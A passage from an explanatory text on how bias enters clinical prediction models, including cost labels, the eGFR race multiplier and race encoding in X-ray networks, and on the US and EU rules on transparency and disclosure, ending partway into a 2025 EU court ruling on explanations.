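A clinician who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice that a model is biased, meaning that it makes more mistakes for one group of patients than for another. Finding bias requires reading the model or comparing its results across many patients. Which method works depends on how the bias entered the model.

| Source of bias | Example | Would reading the model reveal it? | Would results by group reveal it? |
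|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | Few images of dark skin in the training set of a skin cancer model | No, though a description of the training data might | Yes, if the test includes enough patients from the group |
| Proxy label | Medical costs in place of illness | Only if the reader asks what the model predicts | Only if the comparison uses illness, not costs |
| Shortcut | A hospital's mark on an X-ray | Often in a short formula, rarely in an image network | Often, especially at a new hospital |
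| Explicit group term | A multiplier for Black patients | Yes | Yes, but not which term is responsible |
| Unequal use | Doctors who act on alerts more readily for some patients | No | Only if the records show who was treated |

Reading a model to find bias works best when a predictor looks out of place. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. None of these is relevant to stroke, but all are more common in the records of people who use a lot of health care. The model may therefore work less well for people who seldom see a doctor. A neurologist who read the list of predictors would probably question sinusitis, but could not find it by reading the weights of a large neural network.

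### Cost in place of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, such software is used to assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

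The software gave every patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure than White patients with the same score, so they had to be sicker to get the same help.

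The software did not use race as an input. Its bias came from the label, the quantity the developer had trained it to predict, which was the patient's medical costs in the following year. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport and the demands of work, and to distrust and discrimination.

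An audit that compared the scores with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Reading the formula would not have helped much either, because every weight could have been right for predicting costs, and the reader would still have had to ask whether costs were the right thing to predict.

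The researchers estimated the effect of a correction in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's own data, again without race as an input, and changed only the label.

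| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve than the usually quoted 46.5%, which comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses. A real model would have to predict those illnesses.

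Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers had unusual access for outsiders. They had the software's inputs and scores, knew the label it was trained to predict, and could link each patient to later diagnoses, test results and costs. But they had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, and their main analyses compared scores with outcomes, which did not require reading the formula. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. An experimental label that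 combined health with costs reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The article describes a plan to build on this experiment, so the 84% reduction was not measured in a corrected product in use.

### A race multiplier in plain sight

Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which an equation calculates from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. For decades, the standard US equations also multiplied the result for Black patients, by 1.21 in the MDRD equation and by 1.159 in its successor, CKD-EPI. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) trace the race adjustment to a 1999 study that justified it by saying that Black people have more muscle on average. They call that claim a misconception without evidence.

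US patients can generally join the waiting list for a kidney once their eGFR is 20 or lower, or once they start dialysis. Suppose the CKD-EPI equation gives two patients, one White and one Black, an eGFR of 18 before any adjustment for race. The White patient qualifies, but the Black patient's result is adjusted to 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, which is above the limit. The Black patient has to wait until the unadjusted figure falls to 20/1.159, or about 17.3. If it falls by 1.5 a year, the drop from 20 to 17.3 takes 1.8 years. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* found a similar delay in real patients, who fell below 20 a median of 1.9 years sooner without the race term.

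Anyone could read the multiplier, yet it stayed in use for more than twenty years. Readers of the equation could see that doctors were treating Black patients' results differently, but not whether this made the estimates better or worse. Finding out requires measuring kidney function directly in patients of each group, and studies that did so reached conflicting results. In the study of waiting times, estimates with the race term matched measured kidney function less well and were too high near the limit for a transplant. An earlier study of the same group of patients had found larger errors without the term.

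In 2020 two US kidney organisations set up a task force to decide whether estimates of kidney function should use race. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the task force compared 26 ways of estimating kidney function over ten months and heard testimony from patients, clinicians and trainees. In 2021 it recommended removing race, and the national transplant network banned race-based estimates for transplant candidates from July 2022.

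The developers created a new equation by recalculating the weights for age, sex and creatinine instead of only removing the multiplier from the old one. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* explains that removing the multiplier alone would have underestimated kidney function in Black adults, who have higher creatinine levels on average. Recalculating the weights reduced this error, but according to *CYSTATIN C*, the 2021 equation still gives slightly low estimates for Black patients and slightly high ones for everyone else. An estimate that is too low can also cause harm, for example by leading a doctor to prescribe too small a dose of a drug.

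A better measurement may do more to correct bias than any adjustment for race. Cystatin C is another substance whose level in the blood depends on kidney function but doesn't seem to vary with race. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* found that equations using both substances had the same average error, −1.8, in Black and non-Black participants, though the margin of error for Black participants was wide. The cystatin C test is more expensive and less widely available.

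From January 2023, transplant centres also had to restore the waiting time affected patients had lost. At one large centre in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of 274 potentially eligible patients received time back, an average of 2.7 years each. Another 104 received none because the centre could not find old laboratory results showing that they qualified. Nationally, 21,119 candidates had gained a median of 1.7 years by June 2025, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants*. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The Chicago results show how a fair equation can still have unequal effects, because patients benefited only if someone had tested their blood early enough and kept the result.

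### Race in an X-ray

An image network has no explicit race term to remove, but it can often predict a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, although radiologists generally consider the task impossible.

The team tested and rejected several explanations. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The networks performed almost as well with one-ninth of the image, and better than chance when the team shrank the image to 4 by 4 pixels. Saliency maps did not provide an explanation either. When the team covered the areas that the maps marked, the networks got worse but still had AUCs of at least 0.67.

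Researchers have since identified some of the cues. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite work that predicted race from only the number of pixels at each brightness level, and evidence that the direction of the X-ray beam, which depends partly on whether the patient can stand, is a major contributor. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays that a network confidently labelled White or Asian and found differences in medical devices, such as the position of breathing tubes, which reflect a hospital's habits more than anatomy. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race predictions relied on other patient characteristics and did not transfer well between institutions. However, local habits are unlikely to fully explain the X-ray results, because Gichoya's networks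 also did well on images from other hospitals.

A network can learn to recognise which hospital took an X-ray from a printed mark or the local style of positioning patients. Suppose that 30% of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia and only 2% of those from another. A network trained on both can improve its score by predicting a higher risk of pneumonia for every image from the first hospital. This shortcut fails at a third hospital and may harm whichever group of patients the first hospital mostly treats.

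A diagnostic network may be able to recognise race without using it to make a diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen describe research in which networks trained to diagnose disease contained about as much information on race as a network trained on everyday photographs. The research also found that differences in missed diagnoses between Black and White patients tended to disappear once researchers adjusted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

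The largest recent audit, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that record race. Within each hospital, no model's AUC differed significantly between racial groups, but many models' false-alarm rates did. At one hospital the gap was significant in 107 models, with a median of 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding in the worst-affected group than in the least affected. At the other it was significant in 54 models, with a median of 6. An audit that reported only AUC would have missed these gaps. The AUCs may still have differed, because a typical test at the first hospital could have missed a gap of up to about 0.08.

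### Deleting a variable

The care-management software was biased even though it never used race, so removing race from a model may not make it fair. Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that this approach, called "fairness through unawareness", often fails because most of the remaining data also carry traces of past discrimination. An address can reveal a person's race quite accurately, and apparently an X-ray can too.

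Suppose a readable model predicts kidney disease from several facts, including the patient's insurance. Patients with public insurance get fewer blood tests, so fewer of them have a recorded diagnosis, and the model subtracts 0.4 from their log-odds. A doctor who notices this can set the term to zero, which raises the predicted risk for one of these patients from 10% to about 14%. If the model also counts clinic visits, and these patients make fewer visits, part of the bias remains. If the developer deletes insurance and retrains the model, the weight for clinic visits may grow to make up for the missing term, and the bias could return almost in full.

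Editing a curve in an additive model, as with the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, has the same limits. Editing a single curve also cannot fix a model that predicts the wrong outcome.

### Changing the label

Changing the label a model is trained to predict can correct a fault that affects every term at once, and Obermeyer's team did this without a new type of model. Checking for such a fault can also require little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method called AEquity, which detected the problem with cost labels using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available.

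Finding a label without the same fault is difficult. A count of chronic conditions measures illness more directly than costs do, but it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Someone who can't get an appointment may have untreated diabetes that isn't in their record. Laboratory results are more objective, but they exist only for patients who have been tested. Hospitals could reduce this problem by testing a random sample of patients, whether or not they had asked for care.

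### Separate thresholds

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the decision threshold for each group before retraining a model. Suppose a network's scores are 10 points higher in group B than in group A, for ill and healthy patients alike. The network still ranks patients equally well within each group. But a shared threshold of 50 works in group B like a threshold of 40 in group A, so it catches more disease and raises more false alarms in group B. Raising group B's threshold to 60 would remove the difference. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this remedy.

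Separate thresholds make sense when the same score means different risks in different groups. If a score of 20% means a 20% risk for everyone, separate thresholds would lead a hospital to treat one patient and not another at the same risk. They also require staff to record every patient's group and to decide what to do about patients of mixed race, a problem that the kidney equation had too. US nondiscrimination rules may also restrict them. Developers can avoid these problems by basing the thresholds on a cause of the difference instead of race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study in which Lotter reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view.

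If a disease is more common in one group, no choice of thresholds can make every measure equal. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, with 100 ill in A and 300 in B. A hospital wants the model to catch 80% of the ill patients in each group, and wants half of the alerts in each group to be correct. Meeting both targets would mean wrongly flagging 80 of the 900 healthy patients in group A (9%) and 240 of the 700 in group B (34%).

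| | Ill patients flagged | False alarms | Share of healthy patients with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 of 100 | 80 of 900 | 9% |
| Group B | 240 of 300 | 240 of 700 | 34% |

The model meets both aims, but a healthy person in group B is almost four times as likely to get a false alarm. Unless the model is perfect, the hospital can equalise the false alarms only by giving up one of the other aims. Reading the model can't settle which kind of equality matters most for the treatment, so someone has to decide.

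### Retraining, and moving to another hospital

Retraining on more varied data is the natural remedy when a group was missing from the original set, but it is less reliable for other faults. Lotfinia and colleagues trained some of their image networks on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category, and the gaps in false alarms remained. They balanced only the stage that teaches the network to represent images, not the final stage that diagnoses disease, so balancing both might still help.

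Developers can also remove misleading parts of the image before training. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs. At a second hospital, this lowered the AUC for predicting race from the diagnostic network from 0.623 to 0.593. The AUC for diagnosis barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. The average racial gap in diagnostic AUC narrowed from 0.078 to 0.068 there, but widened slightly at the original hospital, from 0.033 to 0.035. Blacking out everything except the lungs hid race better but cut the diagnostic AUC to 0.696. These gains are small, and neither method hid race completely.

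A correction that works in one hospital may fail in another. Lotfinia and colleagues cite research by Yang and others in which models adjusted to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new datasets. Hospitals differ in their patients, machines and reasons for ordering a scan. If a network gives higher scores to images taken at the bedside, most of its false alarms will involve whichever group a hospital most often scans in bed, and that group can differ between hospitals.

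Combining hospitals in one test can also give misleading results. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all their patients, 40 of the 117 models had significantly different AUCs by race, although none did within either hospital. All the Hispanic patients came from one hospital and most of the Asian patients from the other, so the pooled comparison was partly a comparison of hospitals. Each hospital therefore needs its own audit, repeated when its patients or equipment change.

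### Paired tests of language models

Any word in a patient's notes can affect a language model's answer, so auditors can't rely on checking a list of inputs. They can compare the model's answers for two versions of the same case that differ only in one detail, such as whether the patient is insured.

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) applied the idea to nine language models, using 1,000 emergency department cases in 32 versions each. The medical details were the same in every version, but one had no social description and the other 31 described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or on a high income. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as was medically justified.

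The auditors could test the models by asking them questions, without access to their weights or training data. However, Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few things about a person are as easy to change as a name. Real notes about a poor patient may also be shorter or describe the same pain more sceptically. A model could treat both versions of an invented case alike and still give worse advice on the real notes. Hospitals therefore also need to compare the model's advice with what later happened to real patients in each group.

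### Permission to use sensitive data

To compare groups, an auditor must know who belongs to them. EU data protection law restricts the use of information on ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, so a hospital checking for racial bias could have no clear right to use the data. The AI Act originally gave that right only to providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and only for systems it classes as high-risk.

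The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the permission to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, it now covers deployers, such as hospitals, and providers of AI systems that are not high-risk. The stated reasons are that bias can also arise in those systems and from the way an organisation uses a system. Organisations may use sensitive data only when strictly necessary and when other data, including artificial data, would be inadequate. They must protect the data, for instance by replacing names with codes, limit and document access, and record why they needed the data. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

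The newly included organisations may do this but do not have to. Providers of high-risk systems have a duty to look for bias, but it has not started yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start dates as December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for those in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices.

Two of the conditions may hinder good audits. The organisation must not pass the data to other parties, so a hospital probably could not use this rule to send patients' ethnicity to an independent research team. It must also delete the data after correcting the bias, although the bias may return when the hospital's patients change. The permission is also of little use to a hospital that has never recorded ethnicity.

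Even with the right data, small groups are hard to audit. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference by skin type in their skin cancer models, but only 689 of the 5,000 test images showed the darkest skin types. A typical test could have missed an AUC gap of 0.07. A hospital with few patients from a group may have to combine its results with those of similar hospitals, while still comparing patients within each hospital.

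### What a readable model adds

Obermeyer's team found a serious bias without reading the model's formula, and Omar's team found one by asking models questions. Outside auditors can therefore often detect bias in black-box models, provided they have the model's outputs, the patients' demographic groups and an outcome that really measures health. Finding the cause takes more information. Obermeyer's team could explain the bias because they knew the label, which is what the model was trained to predict. A company can disclose the label in one sentence without publishing the model's weights.

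A white-box model makes some faults visible before any patient is harmed, mainly explicit group terms and predictors that make no medical sense. It also makes a correction easier to check and a past harm easier to repair. After the race term was removed from the kidney equation, a transplant centre could use a patient's old blood test to recalculate the result and find the date on which the patient should have qualified. Patients whom the care-management software passed over can't have their results recalculated without the manufacturer's help. But the kidney equation delayed transplants for years even though it was readable, and it changed only after people questioned the reason for the race term and compared the alternatives with measured kidney function.

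## Trade secrecy and the rules on disclosure

Outside auditors rarely get as much access to a company's software as Obermeyer's team had. Companies often treat a model's formula and training data, and sometimes its test results, as trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes steps to keep secret.

### The Epic sepsis model

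Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, built a model that warns staff when an inpatient may be developing sepsis. The original version is a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Epic developed it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although little information about its performance was public.

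Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a large independent test in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the scores from 38,455 hospital stays with the patients who developed sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, which is within the range Epic recommended, the results were as follows:

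| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already begun to treat many of the cases it found. Only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, had an alert and had not received antibiotics in time.

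Epic objected that the test left out the tuning a hospital should do before switching on the alert. It also said that administrators at its customers' hospitals could see the full formula. If so, a few people in each hospital could inspect the model, but it was still a black box to the doctors who received the alerts, the patients and outside researchers.

Wong's team could test the model using only its scores and the patients' outcomes, but the formula would have helped to explain the poor result. One of the model's inputs was whether a clinician had ordered antibiotics, which often means the clinician already suspects an infection. A doctor reading the list of inputs could have asked how useful a warning would be if it depended partly on the doctor's own suspicion.

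A later Michigan study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, measured how much this timing matters. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It was 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance when they also left out those made after doctors had begun to act. These figures all describe the same model in the same hospital, so a company discloses very little if it publishes an AUC without saying which predictions it counted.

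Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders, and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. These changes address the main criticisms. But local training means that each hospital may have a slightly different model, so a test in Michigan is no longer good evidence about the version used elsewhere.

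### How much the makers of approved devices publish

Epic's model reached hospitals as part of a record system. Companies that sell AI as a medical device have to satisfy a regulator first, but they don't have to publish much of what they submit.

In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr and colleagues (2024) scored the public documents for 14 radiology AI products authorised for sale in Europe. Their questionnaire covered topics such as intended use, training data, testing and known limits. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the possible points, with a median of 29.1%. Companies tended to describe what a product was for but leave out who was in the training data.

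*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, a 2025 review in *npj Digital Medicine*, covered the public summaries of 1,012 devices. The average summary scored 3.3 out of 17 for transparency, and more than half gave no performance measure, such as sensitivity. The FDA and its partners issued principles for good practice in 2021, and later summaries scored 0.88 points higher, a small improvement.

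The two audits used different questions, so they can't show whether Europe or the United States does better. They also measure only what is public. A company may give a regulator or a customer far more, and a product with a poor score may still work well. But researchers who want to know whether a skin cancer model's data included dark skin, and hospitals drawing up a shortlist, have to start from the public documents.

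The law is partly responsible for the gap in public information. European device law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, and most diagnostic software is in neither group. The US summary exists mainly to show that a new device resembles an older one. Journal articles supply some of the missing information. Reviews of AI radiology products on the European market found peer-reviewed evidence for 36% of products in 2020 and 66% a few years later.

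### What the disclosure rules open

Several laws and rules require companies to hand over more than they would choose to publish. They differ in who gets the information and in whether it lets that person follow the model's calculation or only describes the model.

| Rule | Who receives the information | Does it open the model? |
|---|---|---|
| US health record rule (HTI-1), until 28 December 2026 | Hospitals and clinicians who use the software | No, it describes the model |
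| US exemption for decision support | The clinician using the software | Not necessarily; a plain description of the logic can be enough |
| US nondiscrimination rule | Nobody automatically; the hospital has to find out | No |
| EU AI Act, instructions for use | The hospital | No, it describes the model |
| EU AI Act, inspection powers | Public authorities, in confidence | Yes, if necessary |
| EU AI Act, right to an explanation | The person affected | No, it explains one decision |
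| EU data protection law | The person affected, and a regulator or court if the company claims secrecy | Not for the person; the regulator or court can see more |

### Model cards in US health records

A model card is a standard summary of a model's purpose, data, tests and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 for machine learning in general. The US health department brought it into hospitals through a programme that certifies electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the programme, which is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Hospitals also need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

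ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required certified software to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool that came with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered: who built and paid for the tool, who it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed, and how the developer had validated it and would maintain it. This requirement took effect in January 2025. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools and keep the information up to date.

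The public had no right to see the entries. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the information was for individual users and the organisation that bought the software, and a developer could limit access to identified users. The rule also did not require developers to disclose a model's weights. A card for the original Epic model could have listed its purpose (predicting sepsis in inpatients), the source of its data (three health systems between 2013 and 2015) and the AUC the developer had measured (0.76 to 0.83). For some entries, including validation by outsiders, a developer could answer that it had no information.

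Such a card would have given a hospital good reasons to run its own test first, because the data were old and came from only three places, but it would not have shown that the model would miss two-thirds of the cases in Michigan. A card is most useful to someone deciding whether to buy or switch on a tool. A doctor who has just received an alert can do little with the dates of the training data.

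### The removal of the requirement

In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop the source attributes, and it did so in its HTI-5 rule, released on 26 October 2026. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes the display of source attributes, the duty to keep them current, and the certification requirements on risk management, including the monitoring of models whose accuracy may drift.

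The letter that the California Department of Justice (2026) sent to oppose the proposal lists the agency's four reasons:

- Most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to use the information, and ONC knew of no public evidence that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at an entry.
- No published research showed that the requirement had helped hospitals to evaluate AI or use it well.
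- Other technology companies that sell similar AI did not have to comply, which the developers of certified records called "unacceptable".
- Removing the burden would promote innovation.

ONC gave much the same reasons in the final rule. According to Nonalgorithmic, it argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the device regulator and the nondiscrimination rule. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, not just the model cards. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven more. The estimate also assumes savings of $108.1 million a year from 2027, continuing indefinitely, with later years discounted.

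A large majority of commenters on the source attributes opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the real readers were hospitals' purchasing, safety and governance teams, not clinicians at the bedside. California made a similar argument, based on an inquiry it had begun in 2022 into hospitals' use of commercial algorithms. Many hospitals told the state that they relied on the seller's word that a tool was unbiased, and that important information was hidden behind "proprietary walls". Some hospitals had removed race from their data without checking whether this reduced bias.

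California also cited the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 responses to its survey in early 2025 rated transparency about AI as important, and the coalition later introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. California argued that if some hospitals found the federal cards hard to use, the agency should have improved them.

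The evidence on both sides is thin. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it, so the lack of published research on its benefits proves little. People who answer a survey on transparency are likely to care about it, and they may call information important without using it. California's inquiry began before the cards existed, so it shows that hospitals lacked information but not that the cards provided it. Nobody seems to have measured whether hospitals that read the cards rejected bad tools more often.

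ONC's point about bedside use is probably correct and fits the experiments in which clinicians gained little from explanations, but it doesn't address the concerns of commenters who had purchasing teams in mind. ONC also treated a comparable case differently, dropping its plan to remove 13 privacy and security criteria after most commenters objected. Gayed (2026) recounts in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* that small and rural providers were the most worried, because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. Gayed approves of the rule and thinks the agency was sensible to keep federal standards for things buyers can't easily verify and leave design choices to the market. But a rural hospital also can't easily verify what data a sepsis model was trained on.

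### When US software escapes device review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, and software can be one. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. The exemption has four conditions:

1. The software does not analyse a medical image, a signal or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
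3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that calculates CURB-65 and displays the five items meets the conditions easily. CAPE, the neural network that predicts death from a chest X-ray, fails the first condition whether or not anyone can understand how it works.

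The fourth condition comes closer than anything else in US law to rewarding a white box. The FDA describes how it applies the condition in guidance from January 2026, which replaced a 2022 version. It wants the software or its labelling to explain the purpose, the intended patients, the inputs, the underlying logic, and the data and studies behind it, in language the intended user can follow. The FDA doesn't demand the weights, so a company could keep an eight-term formula secret and try to qualify with a good description of it, although a doctor who has only the description can't redo the calculation.

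Under the guidance, software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because a clinician has too little time to review the basis of the advice. The 2022 version gave an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis as an example of a device. On this reading, even a fully readable sepsis alert needs FDA review, and the FDA authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis, in 2024. The 2026 version is more lenient for slower decisions. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is medically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions.

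The exemption has two weaknesses. A company can decide that its product qualifies without asking the FDA, so nobody may check the claim until something goes wrong. The exemption also relies on clinicians to review the basis for advice when they can, and to notice mistakes. The antidepressant and apartment-price experiments give reason to doubt that they will.

The FDA does not review the accuracy of software that meets the conditions. This includes much of the decision support inside record systems, which is also the software that the source attributes covered. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for these tools.

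### What the nondiscrimination rule still requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every US hospital. A 2024 regulation applies it to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper scores as well as neural networks. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

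The duty falls on the hospital, and the regulation does not require the seller to tell the hospital anything. Until HTI-5 takes effect, a hospital can look up in the source attributes whether a tool uses race. After that, it will have to ask the seller, and a seller that wants to keep this secret can refuse unless a contract requires disclosure. California warned that the change would make compliance much more difficult.

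A search for sensitive inputs would have found the race multiplier in the kidney equation but not the bias in the care-management software. The general ban on discrimination still applies to tools like the care-management software, but a hospital that checks only lists of inputs will not discover their bias.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is broader because it puts duties on both the company and the hospital. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent body to assess it. That includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A points score that experts wrote by hand may not count as AI under the Act.

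The Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. The company must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may fail and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. The instructions must also describe any technical means of explaining the output. A company can meet these requirements with a black box such as a deep network if it describes the network honestly and gives users what they need to work with its results.

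Logging makes it possible to reconstruct what happened. The system must automatically record events while it runs, and the hospital must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Suppose a patient dies after a sepsis model failed to raise an alert. The logs could show whether the software was running, what data it had received and what score it gave. They would not show why the network turned those data into that score, but they would separate a fault in the model from a missing blood test. (Who has to pay for either fault is a question for liability law.)

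Human oversight is the third duty. The company must design the system so that the people in charge of it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The hospital must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority. Clinicians in experiments often followed bad advice, so naming an overseer will probably achieve little unless someone also measures how often staff accept the system's mistakes.

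Public authorities are the only outsiders who can inspect the model itself. The company must write technical documentation on the system's design and logic, and authorities can demand full access to this documentation and to the training and testing data. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other tests have not been enough. Because authorities must keep trade secrets confidential, they can inspect the system without revealing anything to competitors, but they need the staff to read what they receive.

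None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to start in August 2027, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 August 2028. Under the Act's transitional rule, a system already on the market by then must meet most of them only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A hospital could therefore keep using an older product for years without the new instructions or logs.

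### The pending reform of EU device law

Medical devices may never come under most of these duties. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the EU's medical device laws that would also move them from the first to the second of the AI Act's two lists of product laws. AI in products covered by the first list has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products covered by the second, such as cars and aircraft, almost none of those requirements apply directly. The EU is instead supposed to take them into account when it writes rules under each product's own law.

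The proposal would move medical devices to the second list. It is still pending and becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

Device makers argue that they already have to prove safety and performance to an independent body, and that a second set of requirements would mean duplicate paperwork and delays for patients. The argument has some merit, because device law already requires a clinical evaluation, instructions for use and monitoring after sale. But the law was not written for machine learning, and it has no specific provisions on automation bias or the make-up of training data. If the reform passes, hospitals would get that information only after the Commission had written equivalent rules for devices, and it is uncertain when it would do so or how much the rules would cover.

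### The right to an explanation and the 2025 ruling

Under the AI Act, a person can ask whoever used a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. But it covers only certain listed uses, which include triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services. A network that reads mammograms is classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, and this use isn't on the list, so a woman whose scan it misread can't rely on this right.

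EU data protection law offers another route, because it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice decided what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract that cost about €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her finances inadequate. The agency refused to explain the assessment in full, claiming its method was a trade secret.

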